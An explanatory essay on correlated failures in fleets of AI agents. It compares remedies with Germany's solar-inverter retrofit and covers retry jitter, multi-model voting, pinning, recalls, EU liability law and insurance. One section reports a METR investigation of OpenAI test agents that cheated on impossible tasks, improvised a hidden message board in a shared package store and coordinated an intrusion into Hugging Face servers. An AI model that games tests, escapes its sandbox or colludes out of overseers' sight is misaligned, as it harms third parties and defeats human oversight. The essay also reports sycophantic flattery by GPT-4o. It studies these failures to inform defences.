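Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), studied the effect on applicants. They use the term *outcome homogenisation* for cases where the same people get the same outcome from every decision-maker, and they proposed that shared components such as data or base models make it more likely. Kim and colleagues tested part of this idea with real résumés. In their simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. The gap shows that the models made similar choices, but not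 that those choices were wrong, because some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

Two replies defend monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that everyone could share one algorithm that combines many independent estimates. In its simulations, this shared ensemble chose better candidates than a market of different algorithms, and an ordinary single algorithm chose the worst. The advantage depends on the estimates being fairly independent, which is in doubt for language models because they are correlated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk there.

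Neither reply settles the question for a fleet where harm rises sharply past some threshold. In a hiring market, each bad decision adds a little to the total loss. On the European grid, solar shutdowns could have gone from helpful to dangerous with the loss of a few more gigawatts. A system with such a threshold can perform well on average for years and still be unsafe.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

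In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, datasets and the leaderboard. OpenAI let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the agents' messages and transcripts with a researcher from Redwood Research. The findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

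On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to obtain the flag. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some explored the internal store where all the agents got their software. One agent found that it could create folders there that others could see, and used a folder's name to ask for help.

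About 1,200 agents later used this improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all ran on one of two OpenAI models, with roughly 95 per cent of the agents on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The timing makes it unlikely that 700 copies of nearly the same software made the same decision separately. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server hand over its files. Another reproduced the method and posted it on the board. Participation then rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to more than 90 per cent. The agents also shared passwords, divided the work, and gave one another assignments. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR found 25 whose reasoning mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 that mentioned helping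 other agents.

The board also led several agents to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. When one agent delayed an experiment it had promised to run, another pressed it to keep its promise. The first agent then concluded in its written reasoning that it should go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did.

METR also traced one small invention, the personal mailbox, in enough detail to tell copying from coincidence. An agent created a folder for its own messages on the evening of 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent did the same, apparently without knowing about the first. The following day, another agent opened a mailbox, read its contents and created a similar one, and its reasoning text referred to the new convention. The second mailbox looks like similar software producing the same result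 independently, while the last is clear evidence of copying.

Many agents had started trying to cheat before they found the board, so contagion does not explain the whole incident. The model already tended to cheat when a task was impossible, and the board gave the agents the means and a way to coordinate. METR suggests that the agents understood one another's cryptic messages so quickly because they ran on the same or similar models. In their transcripts, 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour showed interest in how the test's scoring program worked.

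The agents also shared a mistaken belief. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, within four hours they had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. One agent passed this conclusion to a newcomer, which later directed much of the cheating. Agents can therefore also come to share an error by messaging one another.

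METR studied agents that had used the board, so it cannot show how often agents without access to the board would have attacked Hugging Face. The best test would be to run the same agents again with the board closed, but METR could not query the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and had no time to check the counts of motives carefully, so those counts are weaker evidence than the messages, the shared passwords and the sudden rise in participation.

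Even under this pressure, the agents did not all act alike. One agent called the activity malicious in its reasoning and took no part. Inverters with a 50.2 Hz threshold, by contrast, were all set to switch off when the grid reached that frequency.

### Where the comparison with inverters breaks down

An engineer could read an inverter's trip threshold from a menu, but a language model has no such number for "attack another company's server" or "invent a package name". Its behaviour depends on billions of values that nobody can look up one by one, and on the material it is given. Two organisations that deploy the same model can therefore get different behaviour from it. Tieman and Markou recommend comparing the whole configuration of an agent, including its instructions, memory, tools and past interactions.

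The model's answers also vary by chance. For each input, it produces a set of probabilities and draws its answer from them, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. Small changes in wording can matter too. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey, cites tests in which a fifth of the answers reversed when researchers rephrased a question without changing its logic. Such variation might seem to protect a fleet, much as staggered thresholds protected the grid, but it protects less than it appears to. Suppose 10,000 agents face the same situation, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of taking a harmful action. The expected number is 3,000, and the standard deviation is

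$$\sigma = \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 46$$

If 10,000 agents each independently have a 30 per cent chance of taking a harmful action, nobody can predict what any one agent will do, but almost exactly 3,000 will take it. Whether it is enough that the other 7,000 don't depends on how many harmful actions the surrounding system can absorb. A common event can also change the probability for every agent at once. If a piece of news raises it from 1 to 60 per cent, the number of agents taking the action rises from about 100 to about 6,000.

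The German engineers knew the trigger and could calculate what would happen at 50.2 Hz. People who test an AI model often do not know which input will cause a failure, and each user sends it different material. This variety makes a hidden defect harder to find, but it should also spread many failures over time. A change in grid frequency reached every inverter at once, while a thousand agents writing code for different customers will receive misleading requests on different days. The exceptions are events that affect many agents together, such as a city-wide power cut or a batch of impossible tasks.

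Someone who reads a sample of the agents' answers may still overestimate how much the agents differ, because they can word their answers differently and make the same decision. One agent might write a careful explanation and another a single line of code, while both install "fastyaml". Tieman and Markou found evidence that differences in meaning are also a poor guide to shared errors. They collected models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, measured how much each pair of models' answers differed in meaning, and compared this with the errors the pair shared on the benchmarks. The average corrected score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart.

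A measure based on file compression did better. If two texts contain the same patterns, a compression program can store them together in much less space than it needs for each separately. With C(x) as the compressed size of text x and C(xy) as that of the two texts joined, the distance between them is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),\,C(y)\}}$$

A value near 0 means that the texts share most of their patterns, and a value near 1 means that they share almost none. The researchers also scrambled each text and removed the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared. By this adjusted distance, the corrected score for shared errors averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. With differences in meaning and accuracy held constant, distance and shared errors had a consistent but modest rank correlation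 of −0.22. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected.

Changing the prompt or sampling more randomly seems to do little to make a single model's answers more varied. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fan Wu and others, who found that neither method solved the problem. A deployer who wants to know whether its agents differ has to compare what they decided in the same situation, such as which package each one installed, which order it placed, or whether it stopped at the dark signal.

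## Which parts of the German remedy would work on AI agents?

Staggered thresholds and gradual responses would work on AI agents that do harm only by acting at the same moment. They would not correct a mistake that every copy of a model makes. Fixing that requires changing the model or the software around it. A provider can do this within days on its own servers, but it cannot reach copies that people have downloaded, and a new version may fail at things the old one did well. None of the engineering or AI research on these points discusses the German retrofit, so every comparison with it is an inference.

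### Spreading actions over time

Suppose 10,000 agents are using an online service when it fails briefly. After a failed request, each agent's software waits exactly 60 seconds and tries again. The service has recovered by then, but it can answer only 250 requests a second and rejects the rest. Because all 10,000 requests arrive at once, it answers 250, and the other 9,750 arrive together a minute later. At 250 requests a minute, answering all 10,000 takes 40 minutes.

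Now suppose each agent's software draws its delay at random, from 1 to 120 seconds. The average wait is still about a minute, but only about 83 requests arrive each second, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{120} \times \frac{119}{120}} \approx 9$$

| | Same delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before the first retry | 60 seconds | about 60 seconds |
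| Requests in the busiest second | 10,000 | about 110 |
| Time until every agent has an answer | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |

Software engineers call the random part of the delay jitter. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends it because clients that all wait equally long collide again when they return. According to a 2023 note to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, most software kits for Amazon's cloud service now support it. The ordinary program that runs the agent should generate the delay, because copies of one language model might favour the same few numbers if asked to pick one at random.

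For scheduled jobs, Amazon's engineers give each machine its own fixed delay instead of drawing a new random one each time. An overload then recurs in the same pattern, so they can find its cause. The German list of assigned thresholds similarly made checking easier.

Random delays help only with short overloads. Brooker explains in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that they do not reduce the amount of work when many independent clients keep sending requests. If 300 new requests arrive each second and the service can answer 250, the backlog grows by 50 a second no matter how well the retries are spread. Waiting does reduce the load if each agent finishes one request before it sends the next, because a delayed agent sends fewer new requests.

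Random delays would not fix a shared misreading. Suppose the 10,000 agents pay invoices, and every copy reads "1.500 euros", the German way of writing one thousand five hundred, as one and a half euros. If each agent receives such an invoice, random delays of up to two minutes would only spread the 10,000 wrong payments over two minutes instead of one second. Staggering worked on the inverters because each group that tripped reduced the power surplus, but one agent's wrong payment doesn't prevent the next.

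Spreading the payments over a longer period at least gives people time to notice the error. If the agents make their payments evenly over a day and a clerk stops them after ten minutes, only about 70 payments will have gone wrong. The clerk still cannot restart the agents until someone corrects the model or adds a rule for reading German numbers.

### Responding by degrees

The software equivalent of the 50.2 Hz cutoff is a circuit breaker, a program that stops all calls to a service once errors pass a set level. Amazon Builders' Library warns that this kind of sudden switch is hard to test and can make recovery much slower. Its engineers prefer a token bucket, which lets a client retry freely while it has tokens left and then only at a fixed rate. If each of 10,000 agents receives one new token a minute, the fleet can send no more than 167 retries a second once the saved tokens are gone.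 Each agent's software can apply this limit without communicating with the other agents, just as an inverter on the power-frequency curve needs only its own frequency measurement.

The limit should apply at one point in a chain of services. In Amazon's example, a customer's request passes through five layers of services, and the last one queries a database. If each layer tries three times, a single request may lead to 3⁵, or 243, database queries. Agents that hand work to other agents could multiply requests in the same way.

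A gradual response needs a measurable quantity that rises with the danger, such as an error rate or a waiting time, and an action that is still useful when an agent does less of it. Waymo's taxis could have asked for confirmation less readily as the queue of requests grew, though they would then have crossed more dark intersections without a human check. The method makes no sense for an agent that breaks into another company's servers, because 40 per cent fewer break-ins would still be unacceptable.

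### Would a mixture of models be safer?

A fleet operator could also vary the models, so that fewer agents make the same mistake. Engineers tried this on ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

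In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

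If program i fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j)$$

For a million tests, this gives about 127 joint failures, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together. All the shared faults they had examined involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher was not the cause. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

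Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also cautioned that they had tested only one, fairly small program. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements.

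Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. More than half of these programs never failed in the million further tests. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs, across all three languages, calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

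The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting removed the errors of individual programs but had almost no effect on the shared mistake. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, but by the paper's counts, the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419.

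Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems, which makes their evidence broader. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Independent failures would have allowed a much larger gain:

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
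|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore helped, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. The stronger models also shared fewer errors than the weaker ones. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, so a deployer should test the models on its own task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) also reports differences between tasks. Across models from three families, scores on repeated runs were positively correlated on a route-planning problem (0.38 to 0.50) but negatively correlated on another task (−0.45 to −0.20), which is ideal for a mixed team.

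Voting also works best when the agents do not influence one another first. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had small teams of agents review code, job applications and scientific papers over five rounds, seeing one another's comments after each. Their scores converged, even when the team contained different models. Working in teams cut the overall rate of security flaws in code by up to half, but certain flaws became more common in the code the reviewing agents approved. Models from different families shared many of those flaws.

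*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) is more favourable to mixing. In its tests, two agents with different models and different assigned personas did better than sixteen identical ones. The two results are compatible because a mixed team can be right more often on average while most of its remaining errors are ones its members share, and shared errors are the dangerous ones for a large fleet.

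A conventional program, whose results do not depend on any language model, can also check an agent's work. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a proposal for managing investments with agents, recommends combining such programs with several models. In the invoice example, a program that compares each payment with the original order would catch the missing thousands whichever model had read the invoice. Such a check is probably a better safeguard than a second model wherever someone can write down what a correct result looks like.

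### Which version is running?

A provider that runs a model on its own servers knows which version answers each request, so it starts with a better inventory than the German distribution operators had. Customers may not be able to tell the version from the product's name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT and, over the next year, released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name.

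The provider's records also cover only part of the inventory. The deployer wrote the agent's instructions, connected its tools and knows what the agent is for, and a fault may depend on any of these. Ron and colleagues recorded the agent system, model and language for every program, so they could see that the circle mistake appeared in all three languages. A deployer could keep a similar record for each of its agents, including the date of its instructions.

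Many providers let deployers choose a dated version of a model and keep using it, which engineers call pinning. Pinning protects a deployer from unexpected changes, but an agent pinned to a faulty version keeps the fault until the deployer chooses another version or the provider retires the old one. Requests to the old version fail after it is retired, so the retirement date works much like the deadlines in the German ordinance. A provider could retire a dangerous version sooner than planned, but deployers would have less time to test the replacement.

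Nobody can do this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical values that determine the model's behaviour, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on those computers or switch off the old one, and usually has no list of who is running which copy. Users may also have modified their copies and passed them on under new names.

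The German inverters couldn't be corrected remotely either, but each was at a known address, and an owner who refused to cooperate could lose the feed-in tariff. The developer of an open model normally doesn't know where copies are running and has no payment to withhold from the people running them, so a correction reaches only those who look for it. Being out of the developer's reach also protects these users from a bad update, and from a provider that withdraws a model they need.

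### Choosing a fix

The German ordinance ranked its remedies and gave each inverter the best one that did not require a replacement. A provider with remote access can apply a quick remedy first and a better one later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
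| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback reaches free users first and then paying users |

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The model receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every conversation, so changing it was the fastest way to reduce the harm. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The order of users comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

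In its early explanation, OpenAI said it believed that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

The tests before release missed this because none of them measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable numbers and released the model. A staged rollout is therefore little help when the first users see a fault as an improvement.

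A ranked list for AI models might put a corrected model first, then a return to an earlier version, then new instructions or an outside filter, and finally withdrawal. Retraining a model and testing it again would normally take longer than rolling it back or changing its instructions, so a provider would often start in the middle of the list. OpenAI changed the instructions within hours of recognising the problem and completed the rollback within two days. A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault. The German inverters had none, because the dangerous threshold was their original setting. A provider would have none either if its model had made the mistake since its first release.

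In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI went straight to withdrawal and shut down the internal research model that most of the agents had used. No customers depended on that model. If hospitals and banks had been using it, a shutdown would have interrupted their work, and OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to try another remedy first. Germany could avoid this choice only because the grid could tolerate a few gigawatts of uncorrected inverters.

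### What can a correction break?

An electrician who changed an inverter's trip threshold left the rest of its behaviour alone. A new version of a language model may answer many unrelated questions differently, and some of the changes will be for the worse. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured this by changing the model and leaving the instructions as they were. The models had to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage of text answered a search query. On one set of queries, the models gave the same grade as human judges this often:

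| Instructions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the passage directly | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Check whether the passage answers a list of questions | 39.0% | 45.1% |

The same update would have badly hurt a deployer using the first set of instructions and helped one using the second. An update can also improve results on average while making some worse. With the direct instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it wrongly graded 5.7 per cent of the cases that the older version had graded correctly.

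Deployers are most exposed to model updates where they rely on behaviour they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance fell in 22.9 per cent of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the instructions did not mention. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to write answers that readers could skim. A deployer that has never written down such a requirement is unlikely to test for it.

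These studies compare whole new versions, which contain many changes. A narrow correction might break much less, but the GPT-4o update was also supposed to be subtle.

A deployer could keep the old version for the cases where the new one is likely to do worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with small open-weight models and looked for signs that an update had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The model's own confidence predicted this best on multiple-choice questions, while comparing the probabilities that the old and new versions assigned to an answer worked better on harder mathematics and programming. Most of the signs need internal data that providers of closed models do not supply. The method is also unsuitable when the old version has a dangerous fault, because that version would still do some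 of the work.

### Exempting small deployers

Germany exempted most plants of up to 10 kW because each added little to the danger but would have needed its own visit. The same reasoning can apply to AI agents: a shop with five of them could keep a fixed delay between retries without endangering a service that answers 250 requests a second. But 2,000 such shops would have 10,000 agents, so whoever grants the exemption has to consider the exempted fleet's combined effect, as ENTSO-E did when it set a limit for the whole grid.

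A deployer's size is a poor guide to the harm a repeated error can do. A clinic with one agent can give a patient the wrong dose as easily as a hospital with a thousand agents. Exempting small deployers is even riskier when agents communicate. In one hiring test, Ganesh and colleagues instructed a single agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instruction.

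Exempting small firms would save a provider little, since correcting a model on its own servers costs about the same for one customer as for a million. Most of the remaining work is the deployer's own testing, and a small firm may have nobody to do it. It would make more sense to give such firms extra time, as the German ordinance did for smaller plants, unless the fault is dangerous enough to require an immediate change.

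### Checking the work

The spot checks that Döring and colleagues recommended for inverters would also suit agents that run on pinned or downloaded models. If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen agents and finds the corrected version in all of them, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the fleet remains uncorrected.

When all the agents use one model on the provider's servers, checking more of them adds little. The inspector has to vary the inputs. By the formula for rare faults in a staged rollout, ruling out a failure rate of p or more with 95 per cent confidence takes

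$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

tests without a single failure. For a fault that affects one case in a thousand, that is about 3,000 tests. But 10,000 agents that each handle 100 cases a day would meet even a one-in-a-million fault about once a day, and ruling that out would take about three million tests. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that such testing cannot establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. They saw no escape in combining several programs, because nobody can demonstrate by experiment that such rare failures are independent.

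Random tests are also useful only if they resemble the cases the agents will meet and measure the right thing. More test users would not have kept OpenAI from releasing its sycophantic update if they had only reported whether they liked the answers. The company has since added tests for sycophancy. An inspector who knows what triggers a fault can likewise test for it by giving the corrected agent that input, such as an invoice for 1.500 euros. A version number can't confirm that the correction works, because it shows only what someone installed, just as the German reports showed only what electricians had entered.

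## Who should pay when a deployed AI model has to be corrected?

The provider should normally pay to correct a deployed model, because it chose the design and can usually change it for every customer at once. Deployers currently bear most of the other costs, such as retesting their agents and compensating for any harm. German electricity customers shared the cost of the solar retrofit because plant owners had followed a mandatory rule, everyone on the grid benefited, and the work was urgent. AI providers mostly have no such rule to follow, so the argument for sharing their costs is weaker. The argument is strongest for losses that hit so many companies at once that no provider or insurer could cover them, and insurers have begun to exclude these losses.

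### What a correction costs

Take again the 10,000 agents that read "1.500 euros" as one and a half euros. Suppose that 2,000 firms use five agents each, and that the provider corrects the model soon after the first complaints. With invented but plausible amounts, the bill might look like this:

| Cost | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault and correcting the model | provider | 0.5 million euros |
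| Retesting, at 2,000 euros per firm | deployers | 4 million euros |
| One day without the agents, at 1,500 euros per firm | deployers | 3 million euros |
| Late-payment charges and missed deliveries before the fix | deployers | 5 million euros |

The provider pays 0.5 million of the 12.5 million euros, or 4 per cent. The figures would differ for other faults, but the provider corrects the model once, while every deployer has to check its own agents.

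Deployers cannot safely skip retesting a corrected model, because the new version may do worse at their task. They can pin the old version, but that only postpones the retesting until the provider retires it.

Contracts also leave deployers with much of the harm. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, AI vendors cap their liability, which pushes the remaining risk onto the businesses that use their models and then onto consumers. In the example, each firm loses 6,000 euros. If its contract capped the provider's liability at a year's fees of 1,200 euros, the firm would bear at least 4,800 euros of that loss.

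### What European law requires of providers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to correct high-risk systems that break its rules. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as biometric identification, and safety components of products such as medical devices. An agent that pays invoices would probably not count. The European Commission's *Article 20*, which reproduces the law's text, requires a provider with reason to believe that a high-risk system does not comply to immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause with the deployer that reported it.

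These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This may have the awkward effect of favouring small patches over thorough redesigns, because only a redesign would make the provider of an older system take on the full set of duties.

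The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which many companies build their own products. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office also supervises most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. National authorities still supervise most systems built by other companies, so a defect in one popular model could involve the Commission and several national authorities.

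The AI Office can order a company to correct a system, and can withdraw or recall it. It may reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from a company that broke the rules. It may also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover, or up to 5 million euros a day for a company with an annual turnover of 36.5 billion euros. The penalties go into the EU budget. The provider therefore pays for its own correction, but these rules do not require it to reimburse deployers for retesting or downtime.

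### Who can claim for the harm?

Compensation comes under a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on defective products, which covers software. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers.

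The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

Under the directive, only individuals have a right to compensation, and they can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The 2,000 firms with unpaid invoices would have to rely on their contracts instead. A patient who received a wrong dose could claim against the maker of the medical agent and, if the fault lay in the model inside it, also against the model's provider. No contract between those two companies could limit the patient's claim.

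A manufacturer is not liable for a defect if it proves that the defect came from obeying legal requirements. This defence would have protected the makers of the German inverters if a court counted the connection standard as a legal requirement. It will seldom help an AI provider, because no law prescribes, for example, how a model should read a decimal point.

Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that could have found the defect but did not look cannot use it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could have written one, so the defence would probably have failed. Member states may keep existing laws that rule out this defence and pass new ones for particular categories of product.

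Manufacturers can normally also argue that a product was sound when they released it. They lose this argument if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that hosts its own model clearly has that ability. It is less clear whether a company that publishes an open-weight model commercially does, since it can offer a corrected version but not install it. Non-commercial free and open-source software is exempt altogether.

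Under the directive, a court must consider any recall when it decides whether a product was defective, but it may not find the product defective only because a better version came out later. A provider that describes a repair as an improvement may therefore face slightly less legal risk than one that announces a recall.

### Free repairs for American vehicles

American law assigns the cost of correction more simply. Under govinfo's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, a section of the federal code, a manufacturer that has to notify owners of a safety defect must remedy it "without charge". The manufacturer chooses the remedy, such as repair or replacement, according to CounselStack's copy of the section. The rule covers motor vehicles and their equipment, so it applies to driverless cars but not to most AI agents.

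Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because some had driven at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road safety regulator, gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
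| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | The software update begins |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway service |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the update |

NHTSA (2026) recorded in its acknowledgement that Waymo would update the software "free of charge". This promise cost Waymo nothing extra because it owned every affected vehicle. Waymo was both provider and deployer, so it paid for the correction, the testing and 37 days of restricted service. It had a strong financial reason to act fast, and the update reached the whole fleet three weeks after the decision.

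The same record shows that paying for everything does not guarantee a good repair. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway service nationwide. It then filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One was for cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still unfinished on 20 November.

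An earlier repair by Waymo is also in doubt. Waymo updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 to stop them from passing school buses illegally, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Someone other than the provider needs to check the repair, whoever pays for it.

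### Do the German reasons apply to AI?

The owners and makers of the old inverters had no choice about the 50.2 Hz setting. An AI provider, by contrast, chooses its training data, tests and release date, and deployers choose the instructions and tools. Waymo wrote its own rule for dark traffic signals, and OpenAI decided to reward answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The German reasoning would fit well if a government ordered every model to include a filter that turned out to be dangerous, and the public would then have a good reason to pay for its removal.

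Who benefits from a correction depends on the fault. If agents overload a shared service or block fire engines, everyone who relies on the service or the road benefits from a correction, just as everyone on the European grid benefited from the retrofit. When agents attacked Hugging Face, they likewise harmed a company that had not deployed them. If an agent misreads an invoice, it mainly hurts the firm that uses it and that firm's suppliers. Those firms already have a reason to pay for a better model, so there is less reason to ask others to contribute.

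Speed matters at least as much for AI, but it depends less on who pays. Disputes with German owners over bills could have delayed the retrofit visits, but a provider can correct a hosted model without asking anyone for money. Payment could speed up correction only where deployers have to act themselves, by switching from a pinned version or replacing a downloaded copy.

Germany also avoided having to collect small sums from a great many inverter owners. Widely used AI models have far fewer providers, so a regulator could easily bill each of them.

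### Why insurers fear simultaneous losses

Insurance might seem to spread the cost without a new law. It works well when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing one million euros through a faulty agent. The insurer expects to pay 100 million euros a year, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = 1\ \text{million} \times \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10\ \text{million euros}$$

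A fund of 150 million euros would be enough in almost any year. Now suppose all the firms use one model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The expected cost is still 100 million euros a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and ten billion euros in the other. The standard deviation is about a hundred times larger than with separate failures. The insurer's capital, like the 3 GW of primary reserve on the European grid, would easily cover separate failures but would fall far short in a joint one.

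Insurers and brokers have warned openly since 2025 that AI failures could produce many claims at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said the industry could handle a single loss of 400 million dollars but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. WR Berkley proposed to exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI, and AIG and Great American also sought permission for exclusions. The insurer Chubb tells its customers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic". According to Marketing AI Institute, Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients. Such a policy would pay if one firm's agent went wrong because of that firm's own instructions, but might not pay for a defect in the model that all the firms share.

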